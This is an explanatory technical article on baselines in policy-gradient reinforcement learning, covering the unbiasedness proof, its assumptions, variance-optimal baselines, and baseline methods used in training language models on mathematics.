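# Baseline subtraction in policy-gradient learning: why it leaves the expected update unchanged and still changes what is learned

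## What is a policy gradient, and what does a baseline do to it?

Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, which improve a program's behaviour through trial and error using a numerical reward. The program has adjustable numbers that determine how likely it is to take each available action. It takes an action, receives a reward, and shifts the numbers so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Developers use these methods for problems ranging from choosing between two levers to training language models on mathematics.

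A baseline is a number that the program subtracts from every reward before it makes the shift. With a baseline of 0.5, a reward of 1 counts as +0.5 and a reward of 0 counts as −0.5, so a scheme that rewarded success and ignored failure now also penalises failure. The average shift is exactly the same with or without the baseline, and most of the theory of baselines builds on that fact.

### Policies, logits and expected reward

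The simplest setting has one situation and a few actions, each with its own payoff. Researchers call it a bandit problem, after the slot machine known as a one-armed bandit, with one arm for each action. The learner chooses action a with probability π(a), and the list of these probabilities is its policy, π.

Probabilities are awkward to adjust directly, because they must stay between zero and one and add up to one. The usual remedy is to put an unconstrained number behind each action, its logit z(a), and to turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

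π(a) = exp z(a) / Σ_c exp z(c)

The sum runs over all the actions c. A higher logit means a higher probability, and only the differences between logits matter. Adding 1,000 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor. In a bandit, the adjustable parameters, written θ, can be the logits themselves. In a large system, θ is the weights of a neural network that computes the logits.

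If action a pays r(a), the policy earns on average

J(θ) = Σ_a π(a) r(a)

The learner is supposed to raise this expected reward. Its gradient ∇J, the vector of derivatives of J with respect to each parameter, is the policy gradient. A small step along it raises J more than an equally small step in any other direction.

### Learning from one action at a time

Only the probabilities in J depend on θ, so the gradient is Σ_a r(a) ∇π(a). Computing that sum requires the reward for every action, but the learner pulls one arm per round and observes only that arm's reward. It cannot tell from a reward of 0.7 whether another arm would have returned 1. This distinguishes reinforcement learning from learning on labelled examples, where the label gives the right answer.

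A small piece of algebra gets round the difficulty. Multiply and divide each term by π(a), and use the fact that ∇π(a)/π(a) is the gradient of the logarithm of π(a):

∇J = Σ_a π(a) r(a) ∇ log π(a)

The sum is now an average over actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities. A learner that follows its policy draws actions with those same probabilities, so it can take one action, compute r(a) ∇ log π(a), and get an estimate of the gradient that is noisy but correct on average. The estimate doesn't require a formula for the reward, which can be a simple yes or no.

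The vector ∇ log π(a) is called the score of the action, and it points in the direction that most increases the action's probability. It equals ∇π(a)/π(a), and the division by π(a) corrects for how often the action is sampled. Without it, an action that the policy already favours would have more influence on the update merely because it is sampled more often. For a softmax over logits, the score's component is 1 − π(a) for the chosen action's logit and −π(c) for any other logit z(c). A step in the direction of the score therefore raises the chosen action's logit and lowers all the others, with larger decreases for more likely actions.

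The resulting learning rule changes the parameters by

Δθ = α r ∇ log π(a)

where α is a small positive step size. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave this class of rules the name REINFORCE. Each update uses one action and one reward, and the learner then draws its next action from the changed policy. Training of this kind is on-policy, meaning that the actions come from exactly the policy that the learner is updating. The average above is correct only under that condition, since the weights in it are the probabilities π(a).

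### The baseline and the advantage

With a baseline b the rule becomes

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(a)

The difference r − b is the advantage. If it is positive, the update makes the sampled action more likely; if it is negative, less likely. (Textbooks often reserve the word "advantage" for the case in which b is the average reward that the current policy earns, the value baseline. The wider usage allows any b.)

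The baseline may depend on the situation and on past rewards, but not on the action just taken. Williams required b to be independent of the unit's output given the weights and the input, and proved that, with a single constant step size, the average update then equals the step size times ∇J. This average is the same whether b is 0 or 1,000, because the score averages to zero under the policy, and so does any constant multiple of it.

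The baseline was part of REINFORCE from the start. The name is an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The factor is the step size, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus the baseline, r − b, and the characteristic eligibility is the score. Plain REINFORCE sets b = 0.

The idea itself is older. Williams traces it to "reinforcement comparison", a strategy from Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. A reward of 5 is neither large nor small until there is something to compare it with, and the natural comparison is with what the learner usually gets. So the learner keeps a running estimate r̄ of its reward and subtracts that. One common version updates the estimate by

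r̄(t) = γ r(t−1) + (1 − γ) r̄(t−1)

with γ between 0 and 1, so that recent rewards count for more than old ones. Since r̄(t) uses only rewards from before time t, it cannot depend on the current action, and the restriction holds. By Williams's account, Sutton compared a number of algorithms on very small tasks, with a single unit that had two possible outputs, and REINFORCE with reinforcement comparison did better than all the others.

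### A problem with two actions

Suppose that action B gives a reward of 1 and action A gives a reward of 0, and let p be the probability of B. Only the difference between the logits matters, so we can fix A's logit at zero and leave B's logit, θ, as the only parameter. The softmax then reduces to the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ)). The score is 1 − p when the learner samples B and −p when it samples A. The expected reward is p, and its derivative with respect to θ is p(1 − p).

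In this example, the learner usually chooses wrongly (p = 0.2), and the step size is 1 to keep the arithmetic easy. The table gives the change in θ for each action the learner might sample.

| Sampled action | Probability | Reward | Score | Change in θ, b = 0 | Change in θ, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| A | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Average | | | | +0.16 | +0.16 |

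With b = 0, the learner changes only when it samples B. Four times in five it samples A, and the update is zero because the score is multiplied by a reward of zero. The older literature on learning automata called this "reward-inaction", meaning that the learner changes after a success but not after a failure.

With b = 0.5, every sample moves θ. Sampling B gives half the previous push. Sampling A gives an advantage of −0.5 and a score of −0.2, and their product is a push of +0.1 towards B. The learner didn't try B on that round, but the update made A less likely, and with only two actions that makes B more likely.

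The probability-weighted average of the changes is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 without the baseline and 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16 with it. Both equal the true gradient, p(1 − p).

The equality holds only for the average change in θ over a single update. The average change in p differs slightly because the logistic function that maps θ to p is curved. With b = 0, a sample of B takes p from 0.2 to about 0.36 and a sample of A leaves it at 0.2, so the average new p is about 0.231. With b = 0.5, the new p is about 0.27 after B and 0.22 after A, and the average is about 0.228. The gap shrinks quickly as the step size falls, and a step size of 1 is large.

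### A problem with three actions

An example with only two actions leaves something out, because any probability one action loses must go to the other. A richer example has three actions, X, Y and Z, with rewards 1, 0.7 and 0, and gives each its own logit. A learner might settle on Y, which is a decent second-best.

Under a softmax policy, the derivative of the expected reward J with respect to the logit of action a is π(a)(r(a) − J). When each of the three actions has probability one third, J is about 0.567, and with a step size of 1 the logits change on average by about +0.144 for X, +0.044 for Y and −0.189 for Z.

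The formula already compares each reward with the policy's average J, although it contains no baseline. With b = 0, the learner never receives a negative signal from these three rewards, yet its average update pushes Z down. This happens because, under the softmax, every push that X or Y receives also lowers Z, and those decreases add up over many samples. Subtracting a baseline makes the comparison explicit on each sample instead of leaving it to emerge over many.

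When all three actions are equally likely, Y's reward is above the average, so the average update raises its logit. Once the learner has shifted towards X, say to probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the average reward is 0.74. Y's reward of 0.7 is now below the average, so the average update lowers its logit. Whether Y is better than average depends on the current policy, and a baseline that stays fixed during training cannot adjust as the policy changes.

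### How a language model fits

The equations for a slot machine also describe the training of a language model. The prompt is the situation, the whole written answer is the action, and a checker, such as a program that compares the final number with a known solution, returns a reward of 1 or 0. The model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the score of the answer is the sum of the scores of its tokens, and every token gets the same advantage, that of the whole answer. Williams had already worked out this case as "episodic" REINFORCE, in which a single reward arrives after many steps. The learner sees rewards for a far smaller share of the possible actions than in a bandit with three arms. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there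 are 10⁵⁰ possible answers of only ten tokens, and training samples a few of them. The baseline may differ from prompt to prompt, so a correct answer to a hard question can count for more than one to an easy question. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, takes the baseline from the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook that runs from the classical theory to reasoning models, uses the standard symbols for situation, action, reward and policy, and extends them in later chapters to rewards from human preferences and automatic verifiers.

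A prompt that a model answers correctly in a fifth of its attempts thus loosely resembles the two-action problem at p = 0.2. The two differ because "correct" and "incorrect" each cover a huge number of answers, whose probabilities all depend on the same weights.

### The same average, and then what?

Williams acknowledged that his theorem holds for every baseline and so gives no reason to prefer one. But he called it an "inescapable conclusion" of extensive experiments that an adaptive baseline can greatly speed up convergence. In some cases it also changed the learner's qualitative behaviour.

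Differences in noise can explain at most part of a baseline's effect on learning. In the two-action table, the changes are 0.8 or 0 under b = 0 and 0.4 or 0.1 under b = 0.5, a much narrower spread around the same mean. But *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) describes experiments in which two baselines gave gradient estimates with the same variance and qualitatively different learning curves. The experiments used a three-armed bandit and the natural policy gradient, a rescaled version of the policy gradient that takes much larger steps on rarely sampled actions. One baseline was half a unit below the least noisy one, and the other was half a unit above it. With a lower baseline the learner tends to repeat whatever it has just done, which the paper calls committal behaviour. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) takes up the suggestion from earlier studies that curbing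 this behaviour may matter more than reducing variance.

The average update is the same for every admissible baseline, but learners with different baselines still behave differently, so their updates must differ in something other than the average.

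## Why does the baseline drop out of the expected gradient, and what does the proof assume?

The baseline drops out because a policy's probabilities always add up to one, so raising the probability of one action lowers the total probability of the others by the same amount. If every action gave the same reward, changing the probabilities would not change the average reward, and the gradient would be zero. Subtracting b from every reward is the same as adding a reward of −b to every action, so it contributes nothing to the average update.

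### The proof

For any values of the parameters,

Σ_a π(a) = 1

The right-hand side never changes, so its gradient is zero, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

Σ_a ∇π(a) = 0

The identity ∇π(a) = π(a) ∇ log π(a) turns this into a statement about the score:

Σ_a π(a) ∇ log π(a) = 0

The left-hand side is the average score of an action that the learner draws from π. Because b is the same for every action, it multiplies the whole sum:

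Σ_a π(a) b ∇ log π(a) = b × 0 = 0

The baseline adds no other term to the average, so for every b

Σ_a π(a) (r(a) − b) ∇ log π(a) = ∇J

We can check the cancellation in the three-action problem when X, Y and Z have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The score for X's logit is 0.4 when the learner samples X and −0.6 when it samples Y or Z. Its average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. The average score for Y's logit is also zero, since 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.

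*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) expresses the same fact in terms of covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Covariance equals the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The policy gradient is the average of reward times score, and since the average score is zero, this equals the covariance between reward and score. Adding a constant to either quantity doesn't change their covariance, so subtracting a constant baseline from the reward doesn't change the policy gradient.

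When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, an integral replaces the sum, and the proof has to swap the derivative and the integral. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) gives the main conditions for the swap: the policy must be differentiable in θ, and the range of possible actions must not depend on θ. A policy that picks a number uniformly between 0 and θ violates the second condition. Its density is 1/θ everywhere in the range, so the score is −1/θ for every action, and the average score is also −1/θ instead of zero. A softmax policy avoids this problem because it gives every action some probability at any finite logits.

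### Baselines that depend on the situation

Most learners face more than one situation. The probability of action a in situation s is then π(a|s), and the baseline b(s) can vary with s. Within any one situation, b(s) is a single number, so the same proof applies and the baseline's contribution is zero. Its average over situations is therefore also zero.

The argument also covers a learner that takes many actions in a row. With everything before the current action held fixed, the baseline term averages to zero over that action, so it also averages to zero over all possible histories. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* uses this argument to prove that the baseline may depend on all earlier situations, actions and rewards. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) state in *The Optimal Token Baseline* that a language model's baseline for a token may depend on the prompt and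 the text so far, but not on the token just sampled.

The baseline can also be random, like a coin flip, provided that it is independent of the action once the situation is known. For example, if a model writes several answers to one prompt independently, the average reward of the other answers is a valid baseline for each answer. The baseline can even use information hidden from the policy. Suppose the learner plays one of two slot machines but cannot tell which. Its choice of arm cannot depend on the machine, so the training program can use a different baseline for each machine without changing the average update.

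### The two-action problem for every baseline

In the two-action problem, with a step size of 1, the change in θ is

- (1 − b)(1 − p) with probability p, when the learner samples B
- bp with probability 1 − p, when it samples A

The average is p(1 − p)(1 − b) + (1 − p)pb. Factoring out p(1 − p) leaves (1 − b) + b = 1, so the average is p(1 − p) for every b.

Grosse and Ba, in *Lecture 20*, a set of lecture slides on policy gradients, make the point by shifting the rewards instead. If a wrong answer pays 10 and a right one 11, instead of 0 and 1, plain REINFORCE makes both more likely. With −10 and −9 it makes both less likely. These shifts have the same effect as baselines of −10 and 10. At p = 0.2 the numbers are:

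| Baseline b | Reward minus baseline, A and B | Change in θ after B (probability 0.2) | Change in θ after A (probability 0.8) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10 and 11 | +8.8 | −2 | +0.16 |
| 0 | 0 and 1 | +0.8 | 0 | +0.16 |
| 10 | −10 and −9 | −7.2 | +2 | +0.16 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 and −999 | −799.2 | +200 | +0.16 |

With b = 1,000, sampling the right action lowers its logit by almost 800. The average update is still correct because A is sampled four times as often, and each sample of A raises that logit by 200. Nobody would train this way because the noise around the average is enormous.

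### What the proof assumes

The proof makes four assumptions. Each can be broken in the two-action problem at p = 0.2, where the correct average change for the first step is +0.16.

| Assumption | A way to break it | Average change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline does not depend on the sampled action | Use b = 2 after B and b = 0 after A | −0.16 |
| The actions come from the policy whose gradient is taken | Sample B half the time | 0.4 − 0.3b |
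| The update is linear in the gradient estimate | Rescale every nonzero update to length 1 | +0.2 with b = 0, +1 with b = 0.5, −0.6 with b = −10 |
| The claim concerns one step from a fixed policy | Take a second step | On the second step, +0.174 with b = 0 and +0.025 with b = −10 |

A baseline b(a) that depends on the action cannot be factored out of the sum over actions, and *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) gives this as the reason it can bias the gradient. The average update then follows the gradient of a different objective, the expected value of r(a) − b(a). In the table's example, the learner behaves as if the reward were −1 for B and 0 for A, so it moves towards the wrong action. If the baseline perfectly predicts the reward of every sampled action, every advantage is zero and the learner never changes.

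Some violations of the assumption that the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled action are mild. Suppose a program uses a running average of rewards as its baseline but mistakenly includes the newest reward, with a weight of 0.1, before subtracting the average. The advantage becomes r − (0.9 r̄ + 0.1 r) = 0.9 (r − r̄), where r̄ is the old average, so the mistake only makes the expected update a tenth smaller. The group average in GRPO also includes the reward of the answer being scored.

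If the actions come from another distribution, the weights in the average are no longer π(a), and the scores may not cancel. The expression 0.4 − 0.3b turns negative once b exceeds 4/3. Importance weighting restores the cancellation by multiplying each sample by the ratio of the two probabilities. However, Han and Hu show that capping or clipping that ratio, as is usually done, generally breaks the cancellation.

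The proof assumes that the update is linear in the gradient estimate, and ordinary training code breaks this assumption more often than any other. Williams allowed the step size to depend on the current weights and on time, but not on the sample. Gradient clipping shortens only the estimates that exceed a set length, and gradient normalisation gives every estimate the same length. Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks, divides each step by a running average of the gradient's recent size, which depends on the baseline b. With all three methods, processing each estimate and then averaging gives a different result from processing the average estimate.

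The example in the table rescales one sample at a time, which is the worst case. Training usually averages over a batch of samples before rescaling. As the batch grows, its average approaches the true gradient, so the rescaled step depends less on the baseline. A noisy baseline requires a larger batch for the same effect.

### The same average step, but different runs

The theorem compares baselines at a single policy. After one update, two learners with different baselines generally have different policies, and each draws its next action from its own policy. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes training as a closed loop in which the policy produces the sample and the sample changes the policy.

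If many learners in the two-action problem start at p = 0.2 and each makes one update with a step size of 1, the baseline changes how widely their policies spread but not their average θ. With b = 0, a fifth of them move to p = 0.36, as before, and the rest stay at 0.2. With b = −10, a fifth rise to p = 0.999 and the rest fall to 0.033. With b = 10, a fifth fall to p = 0.0002 and the rest rise to 0.649.

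Their second steps also differ on average. The expected change is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when p is near 0 or 1 and largest at p = 0.5. Averaged over each population, the second change in θ is 0.174 with b = 0, 0.025 with b = −10 and 0.182 with b = 10. The theorem holds for each learner at its current policy, but it doesn't cover averages over learners whose policies have diverged. After the first step, every comparison between training runs involves such averages.

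In a less contrived case, Liu and colleagues trained one policy on two three-armed bandits. Each round used one of the two at random, and the policy could not tell which. The arms paid 1, 0.9 and 0.8 on one bandit and 0.4, 0.2 and 0 on the other, so the first arm was best on both. They compared three baselines: zero, the policy's average reward over both bandits, and its average reward on the bandit in use. All three satisfy the theorem's conditions, but in simulations with 4,000 runs, they had led to sharply different policies after 100 updates.

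The step size of 2 in that experiment and the step size of 1 in the examples here are both large. With very small steps, the learner collects many samples before its policy changes much, so the differences between samples largely average out. Learners with different fixed baselines then follow nearly the same path over a given total distance. How small the steps must be depends on the baseline. At b = 1,000, even a step size of 0.001 produces single changes of 0.8.

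### A baseline is not a shift of every reward

In a bandit, subtracting a constant baseline from the reward is the same as lowering every reward by that constant. The two differ when the learner acts over many time steps and can influence how many there are. An episode is a run of steps that ends, and the return is the sum of the rewards from the current step to the end of the episode. In policy-gradient learning, the learner subtracts the baseline from the return once, when it computes the update for an action. Lowering the reward at every time step by c lowers the return by c times the number of steps remaining.

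Suppose a learner can leave at once for a reward of 1 or take a longer route of four steps with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 2. The longer route is better because its total reward is 2.

| | Leave at once | Longer route |
|---|---|---|
| Original return | 1 | 2 |
| Baseline of 0.5 subtracted from the return | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 subtracted from the reward at every step | 0.5 | 0 |

The baseline keeps the gap between the routes' expected returns at 1. The per-step shift subtracts four times as much from the longer route's return as from the shorter one's, which changes the gap to −0.5 and makes leaving the better choice. If p is the probability of choosing the longer route, the average update to its logit is p(1 − p) times the gap. The shift therefore changes the average update from p(1 − p) to −0.5 p(1 − p), so the learner tends to choose the longer route less often, even though it was better under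 the original rewards.

Adding a constant has the opposite effect. If the rewards on the longer route totaled only 0.5, leaving would be better, but adding 0.25 per step would bring the returns to 1.25 for leaving and 1.5 for staying. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, state more generally that subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes it optimal to end the episode as quickly as possible, and adding a large enough one encourages the learner to prolong it.

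The per-step shift fails for the same reason as a baseline that depends on the action. The amount it subtracts depends on the number of steps remaining, which depends on the action the learner has just chosen. If every episode had the same fixed length, the number of steps remaining would depend only on the time, and the shift would be a valid baseline. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the baseline "not a reward-shaping term", since it should leave the learner's objective unchanged.

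Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged in tasks that never end. Learners in such tasks usually discount future rewards, multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γ^k for some γ below 1. Adding c to the reward at every step then adds c/(1 − γ) to every return under any policy. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) therefore limits reward shifts to never-ending tasks. The shift may still make learning worse. The same study cites experiments on two small never-ending tasks in which DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, did poorly when all rewards shared an offset.

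De Asis and colleagues also give a correction for tasks that end. The program subtracts b from the reward at every step before the last and b/(1 − γ) at the last, as though the episode continued forever with zero rewards and b were subtracted from those too. The discounted total of the subtractions is then b/(1 − γ) for an episode of any length. In the version without discounting, the program subtracts b only at the final step. This lowers every episode's return by b, as a constant baseline would, so the longer route's return in the example is still higher by 1.

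When a language model is rewarded only at the end of an answer, a constant subtracted from that reward is a baseline. A constant bonus for each token is not, because the total bonus depends on the answer's length, which the model chooses. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each token adds 0.001, then a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens earns 2 in total, while a correct one of 500 tokens earns 1.5.

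## How does the baseline change the noise, and which baseline is least noisy?

The baseline b affects how widely single-sample updates scatter around the true gradient. They scatter least when b is an average of the rewards weighted toward actions with large scores. Most training programs instead subtract an estimate of the policy's plain average reward, which can be noisier than subtracting nothing when the policy is already good.

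### Variance as a function of b

The usual measure of noise is the variance, the average squared distance between an estimate and its mean. For a gradient with many components, we add up the variances of the components. Let g = (r − b) s be the estimate from one sample, where s is the score, and let |s|² be the sum of its squared components. Writing E for the average over actions drawn from the policy,

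Var(g) = E[(r − b)² |s|²] − |∇J|²

The last term doesn't depend on b, since the average update is the same for every baseline. Expanding the square gives

Var(g) = b² E[|s|²] − 2b E[r |s|²] + E[r² |s|²] − |∇J|²

As a function of b this is a parabola that opens upwards. Setting its derivative to zero gives the minimum-variance baseline:

b* = E[r |s|²] / E[|s|²]

This average weights each reward by the squared length of its action's score. An action whose score is three times as long counts nine times as much per sample, because the update multiplies any gap between reward and baseline by the score.

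Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derived the condition behind this formula and showed that it contains an earlier result by Dayan (1990) for problems with two actions. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to baselines that vary with what the learner observes. *Beyond variance reduction* also cites Peters and Schaal (2008), who worked on motor skills. Greensmith and colleagues proved a useful companion formula for the cost of missing the optimum:

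Var(g) at b = Var(g) at b* + E[|s|²] (b − b*)²

A baseline that is half a unit too high is therefore just as noisy as one that is half a unit too low, even though the two can lead to different policies.

### The two-action problem

In the two-action problem, the change in θ is (1 − b)(1 − p) after B and bp after A. These two values differ by 1 − p − b. A quantity that takes one value with probability p and another with probability 1 − p has a variance of p(1 − p) times the squared difference, so

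Var(g) = p(1 − p)(1 − p − b)²

The variance is smallest at b = 1 − p, where it is zero. Pulling either arm then changes θ by p(1 − p), so the learner gets the exact gradient from a single pull. Dayan's rule for two actions, which weights each action's reward by the probability of the *other* action, gives the same baseline.

The table compares three baselines for two learners, one usually wrong and the other usually right. The average change is +0.09 in every row.

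| p | Baseline | Change after B | Change after A | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None, b = 0 | +0.9 | 0 | 0.0729 |
| 0.1 | Value, b = 0.1 | +0.81 | +0.01 | 0.0576 |
| 0.1 | Minimum-variance, b = 0.9 | +0.09 | +0.09 | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, b = 0 | +0.1 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| 0.9 | Value, b = 0.9 | +0.01 | +0.81 | 0.0576 |
| 0.9 | Minimum-variance, b = 0.1 | +0.09 | +0.09 | 0 |

At p = 0.9, the value baseline has 64 times the variance of no baseline. Averaging n independent samples divides the variance by n, so a learner with the value baseline would need 64 samples to match the precision of one sample without it. *ABC* (Pan, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) uses the same bandit as a counterexample to the belief that the value baseline always reduces variance, and puts the crossover, above which the value baseline has more variance than no baseline, at p = 2/3. This follows from the formula, because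 the distance from the optimum is 1 − p for b = 0 and |1 − 2p| for b = p, and the second distance is larger when p exceeds 2/3.

The cause is the uneven size of the scores. At p = 0.9 the score is 0.1 for B and −0.9 for A, with squares of 0.01 and 0.81. The learner samples B nine times as often, but A still has 90% of the weight in b* (0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081, against 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for B). Since A's reward is 0, b* is close to zero. The value baseline weights rewards by frequency alone, so it is close to B's reward of 1. This makes the advantage small for B, whose small score would keep its updates small anyway, but leaves an advantage of −0.9 for A, whose score is large. As a result, nine updates in ten barely move θ, and the tenth has size 0.81.

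### When the average reward is a good choice

*Beyond variance reduction* gives the gap between the two baselines in general:

value baseline = b* − Cov(r, |s|²) / E[|s|²]

The average reward is the least noisy baseline, b*, when rewards and squared scores are uncorrelated. In the two-action problem, this happens only at p = 0.5. As a learner improves, it takes high-reward actions more often and their scores shrink, so the covariance becomes negative and the average reward rises above b*.

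The three-action problem, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, follows the same pattern. For a softmax over logits, the squared length of the score of action a is

|s|² = 1 − 2π(a) + Σ_c π(c)²

and the variances come out as follows.

| Probabilities of X, Y and Z | No baseline | Value baseline | Minimum-variance baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.273 | 0.059 (b = 0.57) | 0.059 (b = 0.57) |
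| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.078 (b = 0.74) | 0.050 (b = 0.52) |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.074 (b = 0.94) | 0.021 (b = 0.40) |

The minimum noise is no longer zero, because no single baseline can make all three updates equal. Early in training, the value baseline removes most of the noise that a baseline can remove, but it adds noise by the time the learner chooses X nine times in ten.

The average reward works better as a baseline in tasks that go on for a long time. Sutton had proposed it on intuition, and Weaver and Tao justified it for never-ending tasks by showing that the least noisy constant baseline approaches the long-run average reward as the discount factor γ approaches 1. With γ near 1, each action gets credit for a long stretch of later rewards, most of which have little to do with that action and so are nearly uncorrelated with its score. On a problem with three states, Weaver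 and Tao tried constants from 0 to 1.4 times the average reward and computed 300 gradient estimates for each. The least noisy constant rose from about 0.6 of the average at γ = 0.4 to almost exactly the average at γ = 0.99. This result doesn't apply to bandits, because their only reward comes from the action just taken.

Greensmith and colleagues also tested a three-state problem, with a discount factor of 0.95 and exact values for every quantity. The average-value baseline gave more accurate gradients than no baseline, and the minimum-variance baseline gave more accurate gradients than the average-value baseline. A baseline that varied with the observation improved little on the best constant baseline.

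### From noise to progress

Optimisation theory connects variance with learning speed through a bound that *Beyond variance reduction* takes from Bottou and colleagues (2018). After one step of size α,

average gain in J ≥ (α − Lα²/2) |∇J|² − (Lα²/2) Var(g)

where L is an upper limit on how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The first term is the gain that the exact gradient would guarantee. The second is a penalty for noise, and it is the only place where the baseline enters. By this bound the best baseline is the one with the least variance, and that is the main argument for treating baselines as a noise-reduction device.

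Noise also forces smaller steps. If the learner picks the step size α that maximizes the guaranteed gain, noise multiplies that gain by |∇J|² / (|∇J|² + Var(g)). In the two-action problem at p = 0.9, this factor is 0.90 without a baseline, 0.12 with the value baseline and 1 with the minimum-variance baseline. At p = 0.1, the factors are 0.10, 0.12 and 1.

But a lower bound can rank baselines in the wrong order. At p = 0.2 and a step size of 1, a baseline of 0.5 has about a seventh of the variance of no baseline, and the bound guarantees an average gain in p of 0.024 instead of 0.019. (L is about 0.096 for this problem.) The actual gains, from the first two-action table, are about 0.028 with the baseline and 0.031 without it. The logistic curve bends upwards below p = 0.5, so an occasional large step gains more than several small ones with the same average. Above 0.5 it bends downwards, and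 noise reduces the average gain. At p = 0.9, one update raises p by 0.0078 on average without a baseline and by 0.0061 with the noisier value baseline. The bound holds on both sides of 0.5 because it assumes that noise always reduces the gain.

### Measuring scores in a language model

The minimum-variance baseline requires the squared score of every sampled answer. In a large network, this takes a separate gradient computation for each answer, whereas ordinary training needs only the sum of the gradients. Two recent methods replace the squared score with a quantity that takes less compute.

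*On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the length-weighted average reward of the answers to a prompt as the baseline. It assumes that the scores of different tokens are roughly perpendicular to one another and similar in size, so an answer's squared score grows in proportion to its number of tokens. If two correct answers have 500 tokens each and two wrong ones have 1,500 each, the plain average is 0.5 and the length-weighted average is 0.25.

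They compared this method, called OPO, with GRPO on mathematics problems, starting both from the same fine-tuned model and sampling eight answers per question. Averaged over the last five checkpoints, single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 68.5% for OPO and 68.0% for GRPO. On the 2025 AIME, it was 50.0% for OPO and 50.2% for GRPO. The largest gap was in the share of 2025 problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, which was 85.3% for OPO and 81.3% for GRPO. Most of these differences are small for a competition with 30 problems a year. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because GRPO divides its advantages by the group's standard deviation and OPO doesn't.

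Li and colleagues reject length as a stand-in for the squared score. In their measurements, answers of equal length had widely different squared scores, and within a group of answers to one prompt, longer answers could have smaller ones. Their Optimal Token Baseline applies the formula for |s|² from the three-action problem to the model's next-token probabilities, which the program has already computed. A token that the model chose with probability 0.99 adds at most 0.0002 to the total, while a choice between two equally likely tokens adds 0.5, at least as much as 2,500 of those confident tokens combined.

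The formula gives the score with respect to the logits, but the method requires the score with respect to all the weights. For the last layer, the two are nearly proportional because modern networks rescale that layer's input to a roughly constant length. Li and colleagues assume the same proportionality for the other layers. They also use a separate baseline for each position in the answer, weighting each answer's reward by the sum of its squared token scores up to that position.

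They trained two Qwen models on mathematics, one with access to a Python interpreter, and sampled 16 answers per prompt. The table gives each method's best score during training, in percent. The "whole-answer" method uses the same approximation of the squared score but a single baseline for the entire answer.

| Method | AIME 2024, no tools | AIME 2025, no tools | AIME 2024, with Python | AIME 2025, with Python |
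|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.4 | 25.3 | 27.6 | 18.5 |
| OPO | 35.3 | 27.3 | 29.9 | 20.8 |
| Whole-answer | 33.1 | 30.1 | 30.6 | 21.2 |
| Optimal Token Baseline | 37.3 | 30.3 | 41.5 | 28.1 |

The token baseline performed about as well with four answers per prompt as with 32, and it used 66% fewer tokens without tools and 68% fewer with them. The other methods' gradients suddenly surged and their scores then collapsed, so part of the token baseline's advantage comes from staying stable for longer. Picking each run's best score on the test problems favours lucky checkpoints for every method. As in GRPO, the baseline includes the reward of the answer being scored. The resulting bias is inversely proportional to the group size, so it is largest with groups of four, though Li and colleagues call it negligible.

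### Predicting the reward more accurately

Other work keeps the weights unchanged and tries to predict the reward more accurately. This is hardest when a program samples only one answer per prompt, because it has no group to average. A common fallback, used in REINFORCE++, is to subtract the average reward of the whole batch, which is too high for hard prompts and too low for easy ones.

*BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates each prompt's value baseline from the rewards on the other prompts in the batch. It weights those rewards using rough success rates, obtained beforehand by sampling answers from the starting model. The paper tests the estimates on a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model by comparing them with each prompt's true average reward, measured with 256 answers. BASIS's mean squared error was 69% lower than that of the batch average, and with one answer per prompt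 it was more accurate than GRPO's group average with eight. The target is still the value baseline, which the paper describes as variance-minimising "under suitable conditions".

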